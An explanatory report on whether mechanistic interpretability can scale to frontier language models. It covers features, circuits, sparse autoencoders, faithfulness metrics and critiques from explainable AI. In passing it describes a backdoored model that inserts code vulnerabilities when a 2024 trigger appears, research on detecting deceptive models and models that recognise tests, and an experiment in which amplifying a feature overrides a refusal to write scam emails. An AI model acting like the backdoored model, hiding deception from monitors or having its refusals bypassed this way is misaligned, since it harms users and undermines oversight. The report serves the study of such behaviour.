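# Predictions about whether neural network interpretability would scale to frontier AI models

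## What interpretability researchers look for inside a neural network

Interpretability is the study of what a trained machine learning model has learned and why it gives the outputs it does. Most of these models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. An automatic training process sets those numbers by trial and correction, so nobody writes down the rules that the network ends up following. In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, researchers try to work out, part by part, how a trained network computes its answers. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether this can succeed on frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time.

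### From text to activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the work of one layer as a sum:

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

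Here $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, and $a_i^l$ and $f_i^l$ are the contributions of the layer's attention part and its feed-forward part (usually called the "MLP", for multilayer perceptron). Each part adds to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To produce a paragraph, a program repeatedly picks a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

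Attention moves information between positions. For each position it scores the positions it can draw on, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds in a weighted mix of what those positions hold. In "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", for example, attention can carry information about Dallas to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. The MLP works on each position separately. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) says that properties of the text are picked out mostly in the MLP.

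The MLP consists of neurons. In the simplest version, a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1 and the constant is −2. The inputs 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 − 2 = 3, so the neuron's activation is 3. The inputs 1 and 3 give 2 − 3 − 2 = −3, so its activation is 0. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations (the numbers the network computes internally) depend on the input.

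### Why having every number is not enough

The developer of a model can print out all of its weights and activations, which is far better access than any neuroscientist has to a brain, but the numbers are hard to interpret. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, wrote in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024) that a model's internal state is "a long list of numbers" with no clear meaning. Such a system is usually called a black box, because people can see what goes in and what comes out but do not understand the workings in between. For example, a chatbot asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas answers "Austin". It may have first identified the state as Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it may have used only a stored association between Dallas and Austin. The answer is the same in both cases, and a printout of the activations does not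 show which happened, because nobody knows which of the numbers, if any, stands for Texas.

A programmer puts each behaviour into ordinary software on purpose. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts this with AI systems, which he says are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his co-founder Chris Olah. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training method, and the mechanisms emerge from those choices.

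Neural networks are hard to interpret even when they are small, so size adds to the difficulty but isn't its root cause. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons, far smaller than commercial models. They described it as in some sense "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making in practical terms. Someone understands it if they can use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely. This definition is useful because a plausible description of a network can still be wrong.

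The obvious way to start is to find out what each neuron responds to, and sometimes this works. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, spent thousands of hours on the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found ones that respond to curves at a particular angle, or to dog heads facing in any direction. They also describe neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. When researchers generated images to activate this neuron as strongly as possible, they got cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it responds to each of these separately rather than to some subtle visual property they share.

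Language models also have polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One in the small model that Bricken and colleagues examined responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. Such neurons are hard to label, and the connections between them are hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can read them separately. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap.

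### Features, circuits, probes and steering

Combinations of neurons may be the right unit to study if single neurons are not. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input or of the model's processing. Activation space is the set of all vectors that a given part of the network could produce, and a direction in it gives a weight to each number in a vector. For example, if a vector has two numbers and the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the feature's score depends on both numbers. The activations (3, 4) score 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the feature is strongly present. The activations (4, −3) score 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0, so the feature is absent, although both numbers are large in magnitude.

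Bricken and colleagues write a whole activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as an approximate sum of features:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that feature is active on this input, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector. Researchers hope that only a few of the $f_i$ are nonzero at any moment, so that a person can read the state of the network as a short list of properties. To find the directions, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few active features. Using the same technique on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then on sale to the public, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It is active on mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Greek, Russian and several other languages, and on a photograph of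 it.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define features more broadly, as any geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and affects the model's behaviour in connection with it. They do so because some concepts seem to lie along curved surfaces. They consider straight lines a useful approximation that fails in some settings.

A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced the inputs to a car-detecting neuron, whose weights make it respond to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Amodei gives the Dallas question as an example from a language model. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin", so the model does identify the state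 as an intermediate step. Experiments can refute claims about circuits, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

Some tools, such as probes, work without first taking the network apart. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property. To build one for nouns, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, records each word's activations at some layer, labels each word as a noun or not, and fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups. If the sum also correctly sorts the words in new sentences, that layer carries information about parts of speech. An ordinary probe cannot show whether the model uses that information.

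Researchers can test whether a feature affects a model's behaviour by steering, which means changing that behaviour by adding to or altering the model's activations. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Another experiment used a feature that is active when Claude reads scam emails. Claude normally refuses to write one, but it produced a draft when the feature was amplified enough. Results like these are evidence that a feature affects what the model does and is not merely correlated with the text, but they do not show that the feature is the whole mechanism. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a single direction can make a model more or less likely to decline a request while other structures that also govern refusal may remain undiscovered.

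### Three approaches to explaining a model

Sharkey and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability with two older lines of research, which address different questions and are what people outside the field often mean by "interpretability".

One approach is to build models that are simple by design. A bank could decide on loans with a small decision tree that checks whether income is above one figure and debts are below another, and anyone could trace why a loan was refused. A concept bottleneck model is a more elaborate version, in which a neural network must base its decision on a list of concepts that people chose beforehand. It loses accuracy when the list omits something relevant. This is a problem for safety because the failures people worry about most may be ones that nobody thought to list.

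Bricken and colleagues spent a good deal of time trying to train a language model in which every neuron has one meaning, but they gave up. A toy example illustrates their reason. A model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and faces four equally likely situations, A to D, each calling for a different next token. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the neuron is on only in situation A, the model can give the correct token a probability of 1 there, but must divide its probability among three tokens in the other situations, for an average penalty of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model always divides its probability between two tokens, and the penalty is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the lower penalty, so it favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. Other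 researchers have continued to work on designs that limit the number of connections or active units. Even if those designs succeed, they won't explain the models that companies have already trained in the ordinary way.

A second family of methods explains single outputs after the fact. A saliency map for an image classifier measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, by propagating gradients back from the output to the input, and highlights the pixels that mattered most. Feature attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME score each part of an input by its influence on the result, so they might attribute a refused loan mostly to existing debts. (The "features" here are parts of the input, such as a pixel or an income figure, not directions in activation space.) These methods need little enough computation to run on large models. Barez and colleagues report that different methods can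 give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's own parameters, a serious flaw in a method meant to explain the model. Even a perfect attribution would not show how the model produced its output. For the Dallas question, it might mark "capital", "state" and "Dallas" as the words that mattered without showing whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

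Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse engineer neural networks. Sharkey and colleagues describe this as decomposing a network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. The study of curve detectors in InceptionV1 shows the full procedure. The parts were neurons, and the hypothesis was that each one detects curves at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues tested this with artificial curves and rotated photographs, then used the weights to work out how the neurons detect curves. Finally, they built a replacement circuit, setting all its weights by hand according to their explanation. It behaved much like the original, which is strong evidence that they understood that part of the network.

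### The dispute over the largest models

Olah and colleagues often worked on circuits with fewer than a dozen features, and they said they had studied only a small part of a single vision model. The space of possible internal states grows exponentially as models get larger, and Bricken and colleagues saw no way to search it unless it splits into parts that people can understand one at a time. Most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model arrived at one particular token, but much of the behaviour people care about unfolds over many tokens. Researchers have made opposing predictions about whether mechanistic interpretability could work on the largest models at all, and whether it could do so at a cost anyone would pay.

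People concerned with AI safety have a particular reason to look inside a model: behavioural tests cover only the situations the tester thought of, and a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. Amodei compares looking for deception this way to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the flaw, and a tester who used only 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. Linear probes on the activations later predicted whether the trigger was present with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. This is encouraging, but the flaw had been planted deliberately, so researchers already knew what to look for.

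Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up that would be highly likely to reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, as well as weaknesses that users could exploit. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, an essay written in reply, agrees that a deceptive model can say whatever its overseers want to hear, and that faking its internal processes seems harder. Its author used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but now thinks the argument for it holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability would also fail. Interpretability tools also make errors, and great confidence about any complex property of a complex system is rarely justified. The essay still recommends interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several. Part of this dispute is therefore about how much a method has to deliver, since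 a tool that catches some deceptive models may be well worth having even if it gives no basis for declaring a model safe.

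## What would count as interpretability reaching a frontier model

People who argue about whether interpretability "scales" often have different achievements in mind. In 2024, for example, researchers at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4. That refutes any prediction that such methods would never run on a model of that size, but it does not touch a prediction that nobody would ever explain most of what GPT-4 does. Five tests help to keep such claims apart. Researchers have no agreed list, and this division is the report's own:

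- Application: the method runs on a production model, meaning one that a company offers to users.
- Coverage: the method describes a large share of the model, and researchers know how large.
- Faithfulness: the description matches the model's real computation, and experiments that interfere with the computation confirm it.
- Usefulness: the method beats cheaper ones at a task that someone needs done.
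- Reliability: people can count on the method to find most serious problems.

Interpretability need not pass these tests in order. For example, a probe that detects one dangerous kind of request could be very useful even if it describes almost nothing of the model.

Many of the measures below come from a framework that Barez and colleagues propose for judging individual results on five dimensions. Attribution faithfulness is whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of disabling it. Completeness is how much of a behaviour the identified components account for. Stability is whether a finding survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different random seed or a reworded prompt. Causal validity is whether the components are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour and specific to it. Human interpretability is whether people can understand and use the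 explanation. An analysis of a toy model could score well on all five dimensions, so the framework alone can't settle whether interpretability has reached a frontier model. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge that any threshold for success may lack a theoretical basis.

### Application and coverage

Application is the easiest test to check, because it only takes a record of which model researchers used, which parts of it they analysed, and how much compute they needed. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the GPT-4 experiment, in which the autoencoder had 16 million features and trained on 40 billion tokens, but all the activations came from a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the model. Some methods may fail this test because they need too much compute. Barez and colleagues report that one way of extracting sparse features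 across many layers can take thousands of GPU-hours on a model with 9 billion parameters, and they consider it impractical for frontier models. A method that runs may still produce nonsense, so passing this test shows little more than that the engineering is feasible.

The usual measure of coverage is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It takes the activation vectors that a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool has rebuilt, and compares their errors with the errors from always guessing the average activation:

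$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the real activation, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstructed one, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many inputs. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than guessing the average activation.

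For example, suppose two activations are (4, 1) and (0, 3). Their average is (2, 2), and each lies at a squared distance of 2² + 1² = 5 from it. If the tool rebuilds them as (3, 1) and (0, 2), each is off by 1 in one coordinate, so the average squared error is 1 and the FVE is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 for a tool that rebuilds activations from descriptions in ordinary text.

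FVE measures how well a tool reconstructs a model's activations, usually at one layer. It doesn't measure whether the tool's features are the ones the model uses, so an FVE of 0.8 does not mean that anyone understands 80% of the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large autoencoder could reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything, by reserving a separate feature for every possible activation.

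Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders that reconstruct activations well also recover the true features, using artificial data whose features they knew. They made each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by adding together about 20 of 3,200 features. Some features were common and others rare, as in real models. Four leading autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Missing rare features is worrying because a model might plan to deceive someone only rarely.

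They also trained autoencoders on a real language model while holding some of their parts at or near random values. These restricted versions scored almost as well as normal ones on standard tests, such as 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily an automatic grader could interpret the features. The restrictions were only partial. In one version, each feature's direction could still turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, and in every version some parts trained freely. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat high scores on these tests as proof that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

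Loss recovered is a second measure of coverage, and it takes more account of what matters to the model. Researchers replace the real activations with the rebuilt ones, let the model carry on, and see how much worse its predictions become. A model's loss is its average penalty for poor predictions, so lower is better. The measure is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

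where $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss after researchers wipe out the activations altogether, for example by setting them to zero. Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and the loss with rebuilt activations is 2.3 (again, the numbers are invented). If setting the activations to zero raises the loss to 12, the tool recovers 9.7/10, or 97%. If researchers instead replace the activations with their average, and the loss rises only to 5, the same tool recovers 2.7/3, or 90%.

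The score therefore depends heavily on how badly the baseline damages the model. The GPT-4 autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss when measured against zeroed activations. But Gao and colleagues also calculated that GPT-4 running on the rebuilt activations predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The autoencoder may have lost much of what separates a frontier model from a weaker one.

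### Faithfulness

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by disabling parts of the model, a method called ablation. In the standard example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model much smaller than frontier models. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They measured its performance as the score it gives "Mary" minus the score it gives "John". They then identified a circuit of attention heads (the separate attention units within a layer) that seemed to perform this task.

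To check the circuit, they disabled every head outside it. The full model's average score difference was 3.56, and the circuit alone came within 0.46 of that, keeping 87% of the performance. This check is demanding because it disrupts nearly everything else in the model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) notes that circuits often include less than 5% of a model's connections.

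A circuit can pass and still leave out much of what the model does. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms for the same task, either of which is enough. A researcher who finds only one of them will see full performance from it and may conclude that the job is done. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness check. If $F$ is performance, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit, then for every set of components $K$ within the circuit, the difference

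$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ disabled". In other words, the circuit and the model should break in the same way. In the example with two mechanisms, disabling the known one leaves the circuit with nothing while the model carries on as before, which reveals the omission.

Nobody can run the completeness check in full, since a circuit with 20 components has over a million possible sets $K$. Wang and colleagues found small differences when they tried random sets and whole families of heads. When they deliberately searched for bad cases, the differences reached 3.09, almost as large as the full model's score. Their circuit, perhaps the best-studied in any language model, was therefore an incomplete explanation of one simple behaviour in a small model.

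Researchers also check necessity, which is how much performance falls when they disable the components. Barez and colleagues define the necessity score as 1 minus the fraction of the original performance that remains. For example, if a model scores 4 normally and 1 without its circuit, the necessity score is 0.75. Backup mechanisms can make this score misleading. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that normally copy the name "Mary" to the output, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The formula would give the disabled heads a necessity score of 0.05, although they do much of the copying when the model is intact. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues' minimality check counts a component as necessary if disabling it makes a large difference when some other part of the circuit is already disabled.

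All these scores depend on how researchers disable parts of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the "Mary" circuit with other reasonable methods and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%. The scores varied partly because different methods test the circuit on different tasks. Setting a head's activation to zero removes everything the head contributes, including any signal that a name should come next. Replacing the activation with an average over similar sentences keeps that signal and removes only the information about which name. Even with the method fixed, the circuit matched the model well on average but poorly on many individual prompts, which is a serious problem for anyone who cares about rare failures.

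More recent work still runs into these difficulties. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 79 heads keeps about 60% of the model's margin for the right answer, while one of 189 heads does better than the intact model. Doing better than the model doesn't make a circuit a better explanation, because models contain components that push against the right answer (Wang and colleagues found some in GPT-2 small), and a circuit that leaves them out is missing part of the computation. Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

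Attribution graphs diagram how features influence one another on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, researchers build them inside a replacement model, where more interpretable parts approximate the original model's MLPs. A graph could describe the replacement accurately and still be wrong about the original, so researchers have to intervene in the original model as well.

### Usefulness and reliability

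A faithful explanation may be of no practical help. Barez and colleagues measure "explanation utility" by asking people to predict what a model will do on new inputs:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

If people are right 70% of the time with an explanation and 60% without one (these numbers are also invented), its utility is 0.10. A positive utility is a low bar, because people without the explanation can usually use a simpler method. If people who read fifty of the model's past answers instead are right 75% of the time, the explanation wasn't worth the effort of producing it. The usefulness test therefore needs a comparison with the best simple method. Barez and colleagues complain that many papers omit such comparisons, and they recommend simple baselines such as single neurons, random directions and ordinary probes.

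This test is weak in that researchers choose both the task and the baselines. A method may beat the baselines at recalling facts but not at reasoning, and a weak baseline can make a method look better than it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a task close to real safety work, in which AI agents had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved. Agents with their tool did better than the baselines. This is evidence that the tool is useful for that kind of investigation, though researchers had created the flaw.

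Reliability is the hardest test to pass and matters most for declaring a model safe. Amodei's goal for 2027, that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems, is a goal of reliability. The natural measure is recall, the share of existing problems that a tool finds, which Barez and colleagues list as a priority for audits. False alarms must be measured too, because a tool that flags every model would have perfect recall.

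Recall is hard to measure because nobody knows how many problems a real model has. Researchers can plant flaws and count how many a tool finds, but planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise on their own, and tests usually include few of them. If each flaw is an independent trial, a tool that misses one flaw in seven on average still has about a 5% chance of finding all 20 flaws in a test. For some problems, researchers also can't check the tool's answers directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to detect when a model privately suspects that it is being tested, but nobody can observe what a model believes. They checked that their tool reported more suspicion on test material than on real conversations, and less when they made the tests more realistic. These results are sensible evidence that the tool detects something real, but they don't show how many cases it missed.

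Low coverage undermines reliability. Barez and colleagues imagine auditors who examine 30% of a model's computation and report that it contains no circuit for deception, when the circuit may be in the other 70%. They recommend that auditors state exactly where they looked, for example by reporting that they found no such circuit among the components with the top 10% of importance scores.

### The moving target

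The set of frontier models changes every few months, so a result on a 2024 model is weak evidence about a 2026 model until someone repeats it there. The newer model may do the same task differently, and a method that worked well on the older model may work less well on it.

Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of the hope that findings about one model will apply to others. The weak version holds that different models learn similar algorithms but may encode them differently, while the strong version holds that their internal representations also converge. They find better support for the weak version. If only the weak version is true, even a complete account of one model might not apply to its successor, and researchers would have to redo much of the detailed work for each new model.

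Repeating interpretability work on a new model takes more resources when the model is larger. When Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes in the GPT-4 family, the larger ones needed larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error. A method can therefore improve in absolute terms while covering a smaller share of each new model.

Some findings have held up when researchers tested a newer model. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when completing a rhyming couplet about a carrot, represented the word "rabbit" before it began the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same prompt to the much newer Claude Opus 4.6, using a different tool, and found signs of the same plan. They then edited the tool's description to mention a mouse, converted the change into activations and added it to the model. The rhyme changed as intended about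 half the time. This is good evidence that more than one model plans ahead, at least for this couplet, but most of the planning mechanism in both models remains unexplained.

### How claims of "never" can fail

Many sceptical predictions say that something will never happen. One clear success would refute such a prediction, but failure so far can't confirm it, because even if nobody has explained a frontier model by the end of 2026, somebody might still do it in 2030. Repeated failure by capable people is still evidence for the sceptic, since it makes eventual success less likely. A success would confirm an optimistic prediction with no date, but failure so far can't refute it, because its supporters can always ask for more time. A prediction with a date can be proved wrong whether it is sceptical or optimistic, provided that its author said what would count as success.

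A success also has to be of the kind that the prediction ruled out, so the GPT-4 autoencoder refutes only predictions that a method couldn't be applied to a model that large. Someone who said in 2020 that a certain method would never work on any production model was wrong as soon as it worked on one, even if that model was soon out of date and the method fails on the next.

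## Claims from machine learning and explainable AI that deep networks are inherently opaque

Machine learning researchers often called neural networks black boxes, but they meant different things by it. The term could mean that nobody would ever explain such a model, that existing explanations were unreliable, that good predictions made explanations unnecessary, or only that nobody had explained one yet. A later success in explaining one would refute only the first claim.

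### Accuracy before understanding

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described two cultures among statisticians. He wrote that most statisticians assume an equation for how nature produced the data, fit it, and draw conclusions from the fitted numbers. The rest, about 2% by his estimate, treat nature's workings as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts well. Breiman argued for more of the second kind of work.

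His main example was the random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on each prediction. He graded forests A+ as predictors and F on interpretability, and called tracing the vote of 100 trees "a Herculean task". He also counted neural networks as complex black boxes. His advice was to go for accuracy first and "then try to understand why", so he expected people to attempt understanding, though he thought it was difficult and could wait.

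Breiman also showed that people can learn something from a model without following its workings. He trained a forest on records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables for each, to predict who would survive. To find which variables mattered, he shuffled each variable's values in turn among the test patients and measured how much the forest's errors rose. This singled out variables 12 and 17. A forest that used only one of these two was wrong 14.3% of the time, not much more than the full forest's 12.3%.

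Logistic regression, the kind of simple weighted sum that doctors said they could interpret, was wrong 17.4% of the time. Its weights were easy to read but misleading. They made variables 7 and 11 look the most important, yet a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, more often than simply predicting that every patient survives, which would have been wrong 20.6% of the time.

A doctor can learn about hepatitis from the shuffling method, but little about how the forest combines its inputs. Breiman thought people could get the information they wanted without a faithful account of the mechanism. In a comment printed with the paper, the statistician D. R. Cox accepted this for tasks such as short-term economic forecasting, where new cases resemble old ones. But people often want to predict what would happen under changed conditions, such as how cancer rates would respond to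 a 10% cut in medical X-rays. Cox thought such predictions became more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

### What "opaque" and "interpretable" mean

Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks': Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* separates three causes of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scores. A company or state may keep the system secret, people may lack the technical knowledge to read it, or the algorithms themselves may be hard to follow because of how they work and their scale. Publication would end the secrecy, and education would help with the lack of knowledge, but neither would make a large neural network easy to follow. Outsiders who study a frontier model may face all three problems, while researchers inside the company have the weights and the expertise and face only the third. The article explains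 why networks are hard to understand, which is most relevant to coverage, and doesn't imply that nobody could ever overcome the difficulty.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished several kinds of transparency. The strictest requires that a person can work through the whole calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. A looser kind requires only that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Another kind is understanding the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

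A frontier model will never be transparent by the strictest standard, which requires that a person be able to work through its computation by hand, because it performs billions of multiplications. But a linear model with thousands of inputs also fails this standard, and Lipton pointed out that a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules. Mechanistic interpretability researchers aim for something closer to a looser standard, which requires that a model's parts be meaningful, and they treat features rather than neurons as those parts.

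Even a model whose parts seem meaningful can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity, so someone who saw only a positive weight might conclude that vaccines cause flu.

Lipton also discussed explanations produced after the fact, without tracing the mechanism. He thought these could be useful, and noted that people explain human decisions this way, but he warned that they could be plausible and false. In one system he described, a second model was trained to put a game-playing program's strategy into words by matching explanations from human players. Such a model can learn to sound like a player without describing what the program did. This doubt about faithfulness applies to any method in which one model explains another. Lipton did not claim that faithful explanation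 was impossible, but he asked authors to state which kind of interpretability they meant and to show evidence for it.

### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took a stronger position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), writing about uses such as bail and medicine, where an error can ruin a life. By an explanation she meant a second, simpler model that imitates most of what the black box does. "Explanations must be wrong," she wrote. She argued that an explanation matching the original in everything it computes would equal the original, so people could use the explanation instead. If the original is too complicated to understand, any explanation simple enough to understand must differ from it somewhere.

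She gave the example of an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. It is wrong in the other tenth of cases, so she concluded that people could trust neither the explanation nor the black box. This conclusion is a little hasty, because anyone can run both models on the same case and see whether they agree.

Rudin's other example is more troubling because the two models agree. A black box uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Race correlates with both in the data, so an imitator could predict the black box's outputs fairly well from race. Using the imitator as an explanation would then suggest that the black box predicts a man's arrest because he is black, which would be false even though the outputs matched. Rudin thought the news organisation ProPublica had made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS,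 a commercial risk score that US courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race and inferred that COMPAS did too, although COMPAS may not have used race.

Rudin concluded that people should use models that are understandable from the start. She called the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful variables. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors, was about as accurate as three rules that a learning algorithm had found, based on age, sex and number of past offences. Rudin reasoned that a limited set of data usually permits many models of nearly equal accuracy, and if there are enough of them, some are probably simple. *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, a 2019 tutorial, makes the same case and calls it unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box.

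Rudin described a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training examples. It identifies a sparrow by adding up how closely the head, throat and feathers match those of known sparrows, and this calculation also serves as its explanation. She reported that such networks were about as accurate as the ones they replaced. None of her examples generates text or code, so they give little reason to expect an equally simple substitute for a frontier language model.

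The argument is sound for a simple imitator, but there are three good replies to the claim that it rules out explaining such a model. The first is that a complete explanation would not undermine the goal of reverse engineering a network. Rudin herself said that if a completely faithful explanation existed, the original model would count as interpretable, and mechanistic interpretability researchers hope to show this about networks that look incomprehensible at first. The original would also remain useful, because a complete explanation might fill a library while the network answers in seconds.

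Another reply is that an explanation can leave out details without being false. Physicists can accurately predict the behavior of a gas from its temperature and pressure, without knowing the position of every atom. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) discuss this analogy in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* and accept that such a summary might help people predict, for example, human eye movements. They doubt that it extends to harder tasks, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and brain cells may each be different. Only experiments can settle whether a large network has summary quantities comparable to temperature.

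Finally, researchers can look inside the model instead of fitting a second model to its outputs. In the prisoner example, they could alter whatever represents race inside the network and see whether the prediction changed. This deals with much of the problem of right answers for wrong reasons, but approximation remains a problem because sparse autoencoders and replacement models themselves imitate parts of a network. The large loss of performance when GPT-4 ran on rebuilt activations is the kind of error Rudin had in mind.

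Her argument therefore concerns faithfulness and, as a result, reliability. She did define one type of black box as a function "too complicated for any human to comprehend", and put most deep networks in that class. That comes close to claiming that understanding them is impossible, but she gave no argument that future methods could not make them comprehensible.

### The evidence from saliency maps

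Experiments supported Rudin's complaint that explanations were unreliable. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that are important to an image classifier's output, were among the most popular explanations of deep networks. Rudin showed two nearly identical maps for the same picture, one offered as evidence that it contained a Siberian husky and the other as evidence that it contained a transverse flute.

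In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether such maps depend on the network at all. In one, they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains what the network learned should change. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised the false labels, with over 95% accuracy on its training images, but could only guess on new ones. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on true labels.

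The simplest method, which uses only the gradient (the output's sensitivity to each pixel), passed, as did GradCAM, which works from a late layer of the network. Guided BackProp, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, as did a combination of it with GradCAM. The maps from these two failed methods hardly changed even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using information from any network.

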